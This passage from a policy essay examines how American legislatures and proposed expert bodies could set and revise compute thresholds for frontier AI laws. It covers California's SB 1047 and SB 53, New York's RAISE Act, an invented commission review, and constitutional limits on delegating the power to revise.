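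The agency would also have found it much easier to raise the threshold than to lower it, because it couldn't change the statute's $100 million condition. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26. At that price, a regulation lowering the compute figure to 10^25 would have covered no additional models. Computation per dollar doubles about every two years, so four years later $100 million would have bought about 5.7 × 10^26 operations. The bill adjusted the dollar figure only for inflation, which would have raised it further.

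Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes, he refused to accept a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He added that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 provided for yearly updates, so his criticism applies more to the choice of the initial threshold than to the plan for revising it.

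### The working group's advice on thresholds

Newsom then asked three scholars to lead a group that would advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its findings in June 2025 and took no position on any bill.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible thresholds by what they measure and finds a precedent for each in other areas of law.

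| What it measures | Possible AI threshold | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Businesses with ten or fewer employees are exempt from some workplace-injury records |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Plants that could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant, need a permit |
| The model itself | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
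| Its impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties |

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that fits the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups should use revenue or head count, and one that fears misuse of a particular capability should test for that capability. One that worries about widespread disruption should look at how many people depend on a model and for what. Compute matches none of these purposes directly. The researchers class it as a measure of cost that lawmakers have used as a proxy for capability, misuse or harm, but they acknowledge that it has the practical advantage of being known before training.

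They advise policymakers to have a way of changing threshold values and also of "revising or replacing metrics if needed", but their principle on thresholds doesn't name a body to do this. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on the group's draft, agreed that thresholds would need updating and warned that numerical ones were particularly likely to become obsolete.

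### How the power to revise dropped out of SB 53

SB 53 was much narrower when the Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May 2025, three weeks before the working group finished. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) still described it as a whistleblower bill. By July its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had added requirements that developers publish safety plans and report incidents. According to the Assembly committee's July analysis, the bill was intended to implement the group's recommendations.

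The July version let the Attorney General issue regulations updating the definition of a covered developer by January 2027 and every year after that. But only a new law could extend the act to developers with less money or ones well behind the frontier. If the Attorney General found that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to promptly send the legislature a proposal.

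The committee then proposed amendments that drew on other parts of the group's advice. The amendments added a $100 million revenue threshold to protect smaller start-ups, and required developers to disclose their own capability thresholds and to have yearly outside audits from 2030.

The legislature had dropped much of this by September, when a new edition of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) listed the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The amended bill removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, and replaced the Attorney General's power over the definition with a yearly report by the Department of Technology. Trade groups including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill unless it was amended, though the analysis doesn't identify who objected to the Attorney General's power.

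The Assembly passed the final version 59–7 and the Senate agreed 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September.

The working group therefore had partial influence on thresholds. California now has the mechanism the group asked for to reconsider its definitions, but that mechanism can't change them. Capability thresholds also remain, but large developers write their own and must describe them in their safety frameworks, so the state still controls none.

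### What the Department of Technology must do

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires the department to "assess recent evidence and developments" and then "make recommendations" to the legislature, which decides whether to adopt them. The recommendations concern how the law defines a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department usually approves and oversees the state's own information technology projects.

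The law also sets out for the department what the definitions are meant to cover: "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced frontier developers. SB 1047's threshold, by contrast, was meant to identify models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. A threshold that follows the frontier would stop covering older models as it rose, however dangerous they were. The section also omits the July draft's duty to report on dangerous developers behind the frontier. The department could still raise the subject, but a reviewer who stuck to the instructions might never look for such developers.

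The department may recommend a different metric, though the present ones tend to fit its criteria better. The criteria include a preference for definitions that developers can apply before training, which counts against capability tests and user numbers. But they also include outside verification, which is difficult for compute when a developer keeps its figures secret.

The state's call for evidence won't solve this problem. The California Department of Technology tells people not to put confidential or proprietary information in its form, and says it may publish every response with the sender's name. Publication lets critics check the evidence, but a closed developer's training compute is usually confidential, and section 22757.14 gives the department no power to demand it. The department therefore depends on what developers choose to disclose. The Sentencing Commission did not rely on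 defendants to choose which records to send, and would have learned much less about crack if it had.

One question for the first review is who counts as the developer of a modified model. SB 53 adds the compute used in fine-tuning to that of the original training run. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, points out that this could make a company such as Airbnb a frontier developer if it fine-tuned a large open model for customer service. But if the original compute didn't count, companies could build products close to the frontier on open models without being covered by the law. Lawfare suggests counting all the compute but narrowing the definition of "frontier developer". SB 1047 addressed this problem with a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which SB 53 lacks.

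The department had apparently published no recommendations by August 2026, when the state's register of required reports listed none as filed (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

Even if the legislature acted promptly, the evidence behind a new threshold would be old by the time it took effect. SB 53 took from January to September 2025 to pass and applied from the following January. On the same timetable, a recommendation made at the start of 2027 would change the threshold in January 2028, 19 months after the department stopped accepting submissions. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which broadly approves of the law, doubts that yearly recommendations can keep the threshold current and says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months.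 At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 2.3 in those 19 months, or by a factor of 5.7 at the threefold yearly gain that other researchers estimate.

### New York, Illinois and two other Californian bills

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, five days before the Californian group published its report. Legislators later replaced the act's original spending test with California's two thresholds. Nobody had yet used the original test, so they had no record of how it worked. A legislature can evidently change a threshold quickly when it is still negotiating the rest of the law.

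The office that will run the act can recommend further changes. California's Department of Technology has a similar power, but the office will have better evidence because it receives the incident reports itself.

Illinois's law, SB 315, uses the same two thresholds and adds the yearly audit that California dropped. The audits could supply some of the evidence California lacks, if reviewers are allowed to see them.

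Because the three states share a threshold, raising it in only one of them may have little effect. If California raised its threshold to 2 × 10^26, a large developer with a model at 1.5 × 10^26 would still have to comply in New York and Illinois. Lowering it in one state would have more effect, since a developer that sells its model nationally would have to follow the strictest law.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors. Neither bill would have given an expert body a say over compute thresholds.

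### Where each arrangement fits

The table sorts these arrangements by the four powers: giving advice, giving advice that officials must answer, making a change that stands unless the legislature blocks it, and making the rule outright.

| Arrangement | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Reviewer's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting other departments | The Secretary | Makes the rule outright |
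| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Government Operations Agency and Board of Frontier Models | The agency, if the board approves | Makes the rule outright, jointly |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | Attorney General | The Attorney General, within limits | Makes the rule outright |
| Californian working group (2025) | Academics and policy researchers | Legislature | Advice, given once |
| SB 53 as enacted | Department of Technology | Legislature | Advice, every year |
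| New York's RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Legislature | Advice, in a yearly report |

None of these bodies can require a legislature to explain why it ignored a recommendation, or recommend a new threshold that takes effect if the legislature does nothing.

All three of the stronger powers are gone, but this is only mixed evidence that politicians won't let anyone else move an AI threshold. SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut their models down and exposed them to lawsuits, so the veto is weak evidence about the board. Trump revoked all of Biden's order. Legislators removed a power over a threshold while keeping the threshold only in the July draft of SB 53, and they removed several other things at the same time.

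### Federal preemption

Congress could override the states' laws and end their reviews. Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study* noted that the working group's report came out while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the threat to these laws depends on what judges or Congress do.

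A federal law that blocked the states' rules without replacing them would remove their thresholds. It would also let developers stop sending incident reports to California and New York, so a later federal reviewer would start with very little evidence.

Congress could instead adopt its own threshold and leave the state laws standing. California's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of the state's act. It only has to consider thresholds in federal guidance. This limits the influence of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, which works with developers through voluntary agreements. If the center recommended a better threshold than 10^26, the department would have to consider it, but the legislature could still keep the old number.

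## Designs proposed for an AI threshold body

Several groups have proposed bodies with more power over an AI threshold than any American reviewer now has. Two writers would regulate companies instead of models, which would avoid much of the need to revise thresholds. Since June 2026, any federal design must also be consistent with a Supreme Court ruling that the President may dismiss commissioners who make binding rules.

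### A named updater, a timetable and limits

In LawAI's April 2025 comment on the Californian working group's draft, Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy and warned that legislators would leave it out of AI bills unless someone championed it. They wrongly cited SB 1047 as an example, claiming that its final draft adjusted only for inflation. That draft required a state agency to update both compute figures every year. Their warning does fit SB 53, because a few months later legislators removed the Attorney General's power to update that bill's main definition.

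Arnold and Bernardo tried to address the worries that make legislators reluctant. If the worry is that companies can't plan around a moving threshold, the law can set the review dates and procedure. If the worry is that agencies lack the skill, the law can name one updater and provide it with money, data and outside experts. Legislators may also fear that an agency will stretch a law on extreme risks to cover ordinary chatbots. LawAI suggests limiting updates with a purpose clause. One sample clause allows updates to cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a named risk.

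The "or" in that clause joins two conflicting aims. Following the most advanced models means raising a compute threshold, while continuing to cover a given danger means lowering it. A legislature that copied the clause would leave the regulator to choose between the two aims.

LawAI also recommends ways to narrow a law without changing its threshold, such as exempting a model that has contributed nothing to a risk after months of use. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses laws with several thresholds. A 2024 bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required developers of smaller models to register and run benchmarks, and developers of larger models to get a permit. Several thresholds take more work to maintain than one, but a low threshold with light duties would give the body that updates them records on models below the main threshold.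 California lacks such records.

### Which kind of institution

Astrachan and colleagues, students at Stanford's Law and Policy Lab, compared four kinds of public body that could oversee AI in criminal justice, such as software that drafts police reports. They were not writing about compute limits. They asked how easily a government could set up each body, how much expertise and influence it would have, how open and stable it would be, and how fast it could respond.

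| Kind of body | Examples | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal advisory committee | National Commission on Forensic Science | Quick to create, open to the public | Gives advice only, has few staff, may not last |
| Legislative agency | GAO; Office of Technology Assessment (1972–1995) | Thorough analysis by permanent staff | Slow, and far from daily practice |
| Sentencing commission | U.S., Minnesota and North Carolina commissions | Combines expertise, stability, openness and regular revision | Hard to create, narrow remit |
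| Congressional committee | House and Senate Judiciary Committees | Quick to start, can put a subject on the agenda | Priorities change with the leadership |

No kind of body did well on everything. Astrachan and colleagues thought sentencing commissions came closest to a balance and advised governments to combine features of several models. They particularly liked having both members who represent different interests and a permanent research staff.

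Their ranking may overrate sentencing commissions as a model for AI thresholds. The U.S. Sentencing Commission gets its data from courts, but an AI body would have to get its data from the companies it regulates. Quick revision also matters more for a compute threshold than for a drug weight, and Astrachan and colleagues found that durable expert bodies can be slow to respond to new technology.

They also argue that a body without binding powers can be influential if agencies have to respond to its findings, citing GAO as an example. But on computer exports, GAO repeatedly asked for a proper study of military uses, and the government kept raising the limits without one.

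### A commission that licenses training

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a much more powerful body to address the danger that advanced AI could cause human extinction. A bipartisan commission, modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission, would run an independent agency. The President would nominate the commissioners for staggered terms and the Senate would confirm them. The agency's expert board would define the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a dangerous model. A separate group of scientists would advise the board.

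Under ControlAI's proposal, a developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A data centre would need one if it could perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which is the rated speed of about 320 Nvidia A100s. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take more than three years, so the second threshold would cover many data centres far too small for the training runs that the first covers. The brief doesn't explain how ControlAI chose either number.

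It also sets no review dates, doesn't limit how far the board may move a threshold, and doesn't require the board to give reasons. Its main safeguard against a badly placed threshold is a list of banned capabilities, such as escaping a test environment, which would apply to models of any size.

ControlAI suggests funding the regulator through fees, which partly fund the Food and Drug Administration. Fees would protect the regulator from a hostile legislature, but if it charged for each licence, raising the threshold would shrink its budget. New York avoids this by dividing a fixed cost among the companies its law covers.

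### Letting a formula move the number

A threshold set by a formula won't become outdated just because legislators are too busy to revise it. The formula might raise the threshold by a fixed factor each year, tie it to the largest known training run, or, as Hooker proposed, set it at a percentile of the year's models.

Choosing a formula also means choosing what the threshold is for. Suppose two laws both start with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The first law's threshold rises with the largest training runs, which grow about fivefold a year, and reaches 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. The second law's threshold tracks the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, which falls to a third of its previous value each year, so it drops to 1.1 × 10^25 over the same period. The first threshold is then 225 times the second.

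A formula can also go wrong without anyone having a duty to notice. If a law had set the threshold at 10^26 in July 2025 and raised it fivefold a year, the threshold would have reached 5 × 10^26 by July 2026, about the size of the largest run then known to Epoch AI. The law would have covered almost no runs that anyone outside the companies could identify.

American law also limits who can apply the formula. In the 1980s, Congress told the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to order budget cuts whenever certain statutory conditions were met. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026), the Supreme Court rejected the claim that this was a mechanical task. The Comptroller General had to judge facts and interpret the statute, which is executive work, and Congress couldn't give him that work because it had the power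 to remove him. Congress therefore couldn't have GAO run a binding formula for AI companies, though GAO could still advise on one.

A formula could adjust the threshold by default, and an expert body could override the formula if it gave reasons. The threshold would then continue to be adjusted even if the body's seats were empty.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that revising compute thresholds wouldn't help much, even if the best expert body did it, because training compute is becoming a worse proxy for danger. They point to OpenAI's o1, which improved by reasoning for longer when answering a question, and to the smaller o1-mini, which beat many leading models at mathematics and programming.

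They also doubt that legislators can define training compute clearly enough. Legislators would have to decide whether repeated work counts when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and when training ends for a model that keeps learning after its release. A company might also use a covered model to invent a more efficient design, then train a new model below the threshold. If states settled these questions differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

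As an alternative, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spends more than a set amount a year, for example $1 billion, on research and development of broadly capable AI. Such a law could address dangers that have little to do with any one model's training compute, such as a spy stealing a valuable algorithm or hundreds of small models working together. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer changes than a compute threshold, and think legislators without technical training could follow those changes more easily.

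The suggested threshold of $1 billion a year would need some changes. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate about 40 times the threshold. The threshold would still be useful because it is meant partly to spare small companies, but someone would have to check whether companies far behind the frontier had started to cross it.

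Companies might try to evade a threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few developers are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They have more trouble with the possibility that small developers will be able to build dangerous models. The drug-discovery tool MegaSyn and the protein model ESM3 suggest that this possibility isn't remote. Ball and Ramakrishnan think special rules for the largest companies would still be necessary, but admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

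LawAI stated its preference for compute thresholds over company-level ones three months before Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote, but its comment also addresses their point about reasoning models. LawAI observes that when two models use the same amount of computation to answer a question, the one with more training compute tends to do better. Training compute would therefore still indicate something about capability, even if it explained less than it used to.

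The two sides could compromise. Ball and Ramakrishnan are open to a law that imposes company-wide duties on any developer that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, perhaps with a spending test. California, New York and Illinois already combine compute and revenue thresholds. A body reviewing such a law would have to check both numbers.

### An invented review, from data to rule

Suppose a legislature wants to regulate models that could carry out serious cyberattacks. It sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and creates a seven-member commission to revise it. The law and the figures below are invented, but each term settles a choice that anyone designing a real commission would have to make.

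- **Data.** Developers must report every model above 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold, and let the commission test it. The commission runs the tests itself because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn, developers have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding them brings new duties.
- **Purpose.** The threshold should catch as many dangerous models as possible, provided that no more than half of the covered models are harmless.
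- **Default.** A new number takes effect after 180 days unless the legislature passes a law to stop it.
- **Bounds.** One review can't raise or lower the number by more than a factor of four.
- **Duty to respond.** The commission must answer the main public objections. It can also recommend steps beyond its own powers, and the responsible minister must reply with reasons within 90 days.
- **Emergencies.** Five of the seven members can change the number at once, but the change expires after 180 days.
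- **Ties to developers.** Members can't work for a developer or own shares in one. Company staff can testify but not vote.

In its first review, the commission tests 60 models by asking each to break into a simulated company network. It classifies a model as dangerous if the model succeeds in more than a fifth of its attempts. Of the 20 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, 12 meet this definition, as do 5 of the 10 trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but only 3 of the 30 trained with less.

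The premise that more compute brings more danger still holds, since the share of dangerous models falls from 60% to 50% to 10% as compute decreases. But the drop from 50% to 10% comes at 5 × 10^25, so the threshold is in the wrong place.

| Possible threshold | Models covered | Dangerous | Harmless | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 20 | 12 | 8 (40%) | 8 |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 30 | 17 | 13 (43%) | 3 |
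| 10^25 FLOP | 60 | 20 | 40 (67%) | 0 |

Under the purpose clause, the commission should choose 5 × 10^25. The bounds allow this because it is only half the old number.

The staff then look at who would bear the burden of the new threshold. Of the five harmless models it would add, four are translation models, which took a lot of computation to train but can't break into anything. Their developers would have the same duties as the developers of dangerous models, while developers of equally harmless chatbots below the threshold would have none. No threshold in the table would remove this disparate effect without missing dangerous models. The commission therefore proposes to exempt any translation model that fails its break-in test twice.

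During the comment period, a company shows that one of its models succeeded only because the testers had left a password in a file. The commission fixes the test and reruns it, and the model fails. That leaves 16 dangerous and 14 harmless models above the proposed threshold. The harmless share is now 47%, still under half, so the proposal stands.

The members vote 5–2 for the new threshold and publish their data, their reasons and the dissent. They also recommend that the minister individually cover the three dangerous models that remain below it, and the minister has to reply. A legislator introduces a bill to block the new threshold, but the bill never leaves committee. After 180 days, the new threshold of 5 × 10^25 becomes law.

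By writing "no more than half", the legislature decided how many harmless models it is fair to regulate in order to catch a dangerous one, so the experts never had to. If it had allowed 70%, the same tests would have supported a threshold of 10^25, but the bounds would have kept the commission from going below 2.5 × 10^25.

### Eighteen months behind

A yearly review followed by a 180-day wait can leave a threshold 18 months out of date. If something important happens the day after the commission closes its data, the commission won't consider it until the next review a year later, and the revised threshold will take effect about six months after that.

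If a measure of capability, such as the time horizons METR estimates, doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in 18 months (2^4.5 ≈ 23). If a compute threshold took that long to revise, the evidence behind it would come from very different models, though the threshold itself wouldn't necessarily need to move 23-fold.

The table compares this timetable with a faster one, in which the commission reviews the number every six months and the legislature has 90 days to block it.

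| Quantity | Change over 18 months | Change over 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Capability measure that doubles every four months | 23-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Largest training runs, growing fivefold a year | 11-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms, improving threefold a year | 5.2-fold | 2.3-fold |

Both timetables are optimistic because they allow no time for the review itself. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's 2014 drug amendment took more than 14 months from the choice of priorities to the day it took effect.

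Bounds on how much a threshold can change each year can add to the delay. If a threshold is meant to keep up with training runs that grow fivefold a year, but can rise only fourfold, it will be about three times too low after five years. A legislature should therefore base its bounds on measured growth rates, and let the commission recommend a bigger change when those rates turn out to be wrong.

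With faster reviews, more companies would face a threshold change in the middle of a training run, which can take up to six months. The law could apply the threshold that was in force when the run began, but developers might then rush to start before an expected change. An emergency power helps with a sudden breakthrough, and LawAI also wants updaters to be able to act between reviews. The expiry date on emergency changes matters because a commission that could make them permanent would have little reason to use the slower procedure.

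### What the U.S. Constitution allows

The invented law requires the legislature to pass a statute if it wants to block a new threshold. Congress has no easier way to do this because the Supreme Court, in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), struck down the legislative veto, which let one or both houses, or even a committee, cancel an executive decision without the President's signature.

Jagdish Rai Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. An immigration judge let him remain, and the House then voted to reverse that decision. The Supreme Court held that the vote changed Chadha's legal rights, so it had to pass both houses and go to the President, like any other law. Two weeks later the Court also rejected a two-house veto over the rules of the Federal Trade Commission, which had some independence from the President. Congress therefore couldn't copy the EU's system, in which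 either Parliament or the Council can block a new threshold alone.

Postell (2026), a politics professor at Hillsdale College, wants the Supreme Court to reverse *Chadha* unless it revives the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking Congress can hand to others. Under current law, Congress can let a body set an AI threshold if it gives that body an "intelligible principle" to follow, the test the Sentencing Commission passed in *Mistretta*. A clear purpose clause would help meet that test, and would help even more if the Court made the test stricter.

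The newest limit concerns who can fire the members. President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners in 2025 without giving any of the reasons the statute required. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices upheld the dismissals and overruled what was left of a 1935 precedent. They held that making rules with the force of law is executive power, and that the President must be free to remove the people who exercise it.

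A compute threshold that binds companies is a rule of this kind, so the President could probably remove ControlAI's commissioners at will, whatever terms Congress wrote into the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, ControlAI's model, is among the agencies whose protections against removal are now in doubt, according to the dissent as summarised in the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026).

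The main exception wouldn't help an AI body. On the same day, the Court ruled in favour of a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) interprets that ruling as upholding the governors' protection from dismissal, while the National Law Review describes the question as still open. Either way, the argument for the exception rests on the history of central banking, which an AI regulator doesn't share.

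Members of a purely advisory body have a better chance of keeping their protection from dismissal. The Court noted in *Slaughter* that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may merely assist Congress, but it also described the power to choose when to sue as executive. A protected panel could perhaps collect data and publish findings, while an official whom the President can dismiss would have to decide whether to sue an uncooperative company. The justices declined to say exactly where executive power ends, so nobody can be sure this division would survive a challenge.

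Designers of an American body may therefore have to choose between giving it the power to change the threshold and protecting its members from dismissal. The Sentencing Commission has had both, and the Court said it wasn't ruling on officials who weren't part of the case. But the commission belongs to the judicial branch and writes guidelines for judges, so it is a doubtful precedent for a body that regulates companies.

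The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority that includes at least one member of the minority party. These rules can stop a one-sided commission from changing a threshold, but they can't ensure that a threshold gets revised. If the President dismissed the minority members, the commission couldn't meet the supermajority requirement and the old threshold would stay in force, much as the sentencing guidelines did when the Sentencing Commission had too few members to amend them.

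Congress could instead divide the work between a panel and an official, as it did for air pollution. The panel would publish a recommended threshold, and the official would have to adopt it or give reasons that a court could review. Congress could also set a deadline for its own vote on the panel's number. This would be consistent with *Chadha* because the vote would produce an ordinary statute.

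These rulings concern Congress and the President. State constitutions set the rules for state legislatures, and Minnesota already lets its sentencing commission make changes that take effect unless the legislature passes a law to block them.

### Objections to handing over the number

AI companies might capture the body. Many people who understand large training runs have worked for AI developers, so a ban on all past ties would exclude many of the available experts. The hypothetical law bans only current ties and lets company staff testify. But honest members aren't enough if the evidence comes mostly from companies, as it eventually did for the computer export limits. An AI body would need its own budget for research that companies have no reason to do.

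The body would still depend on companies for some facts, above all training compute. It could require the two separate calculations that Erben and colleagues recommend, and investigate if the results differed. That would expose many false figures, but not a training run that a company never reported. Penalties and whistleblower protection would help, but a body that relies on reports cannot rule out a secret run.

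A more basic complaint is that unelected experts shouldn't decide whom a law covers. The usual reply is that the legislature sets the purpose and bounds, and can overrule the result. But majorities of both houses of Congress could oppose a new threshold and still lose if the President vetoed their bill. Justice Byron White foresaw this problem in his *Chadha* dissent, where he wrote that without the legislative veto, Congress had to write impossibly detailed laws or give its lawmaking power away. Narrow bounds are the best available answer because they limit how much power Congress gives away at a time.

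Presidents will also want to appoint people who agree with them, and after *Slaughter* they can probably remove those who don't from any federal body that makes binding rules. SB 1047 would have divided the appointments among the governor and the legislature, but a federal body couldn't rely on divided appointments if the President can dismiss members at will. Publishing the data and fixing the method in advance offers some protection, because a new majority that reached a different result from the same 60 models would have to explain what it had changed. It could still give a defensible reason, as the EPA did when two Administrators used different methods to set the standard for fine particles.

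Finally, a schedule with bounds would give companies more certainty than a fixed number, though they may object that they can't plan around a number that changes. A legislature can rewrite a fixed number at any time, and developers in Europe have spent more than a year expecting a change with no date. Under the invented law, with the threshold at 10^26, a developer planning a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would know that the next ordinary review couldn't bring its model under the rules, and one planning a run of 5 × 10^26 would know that the review couldn't exempt it.
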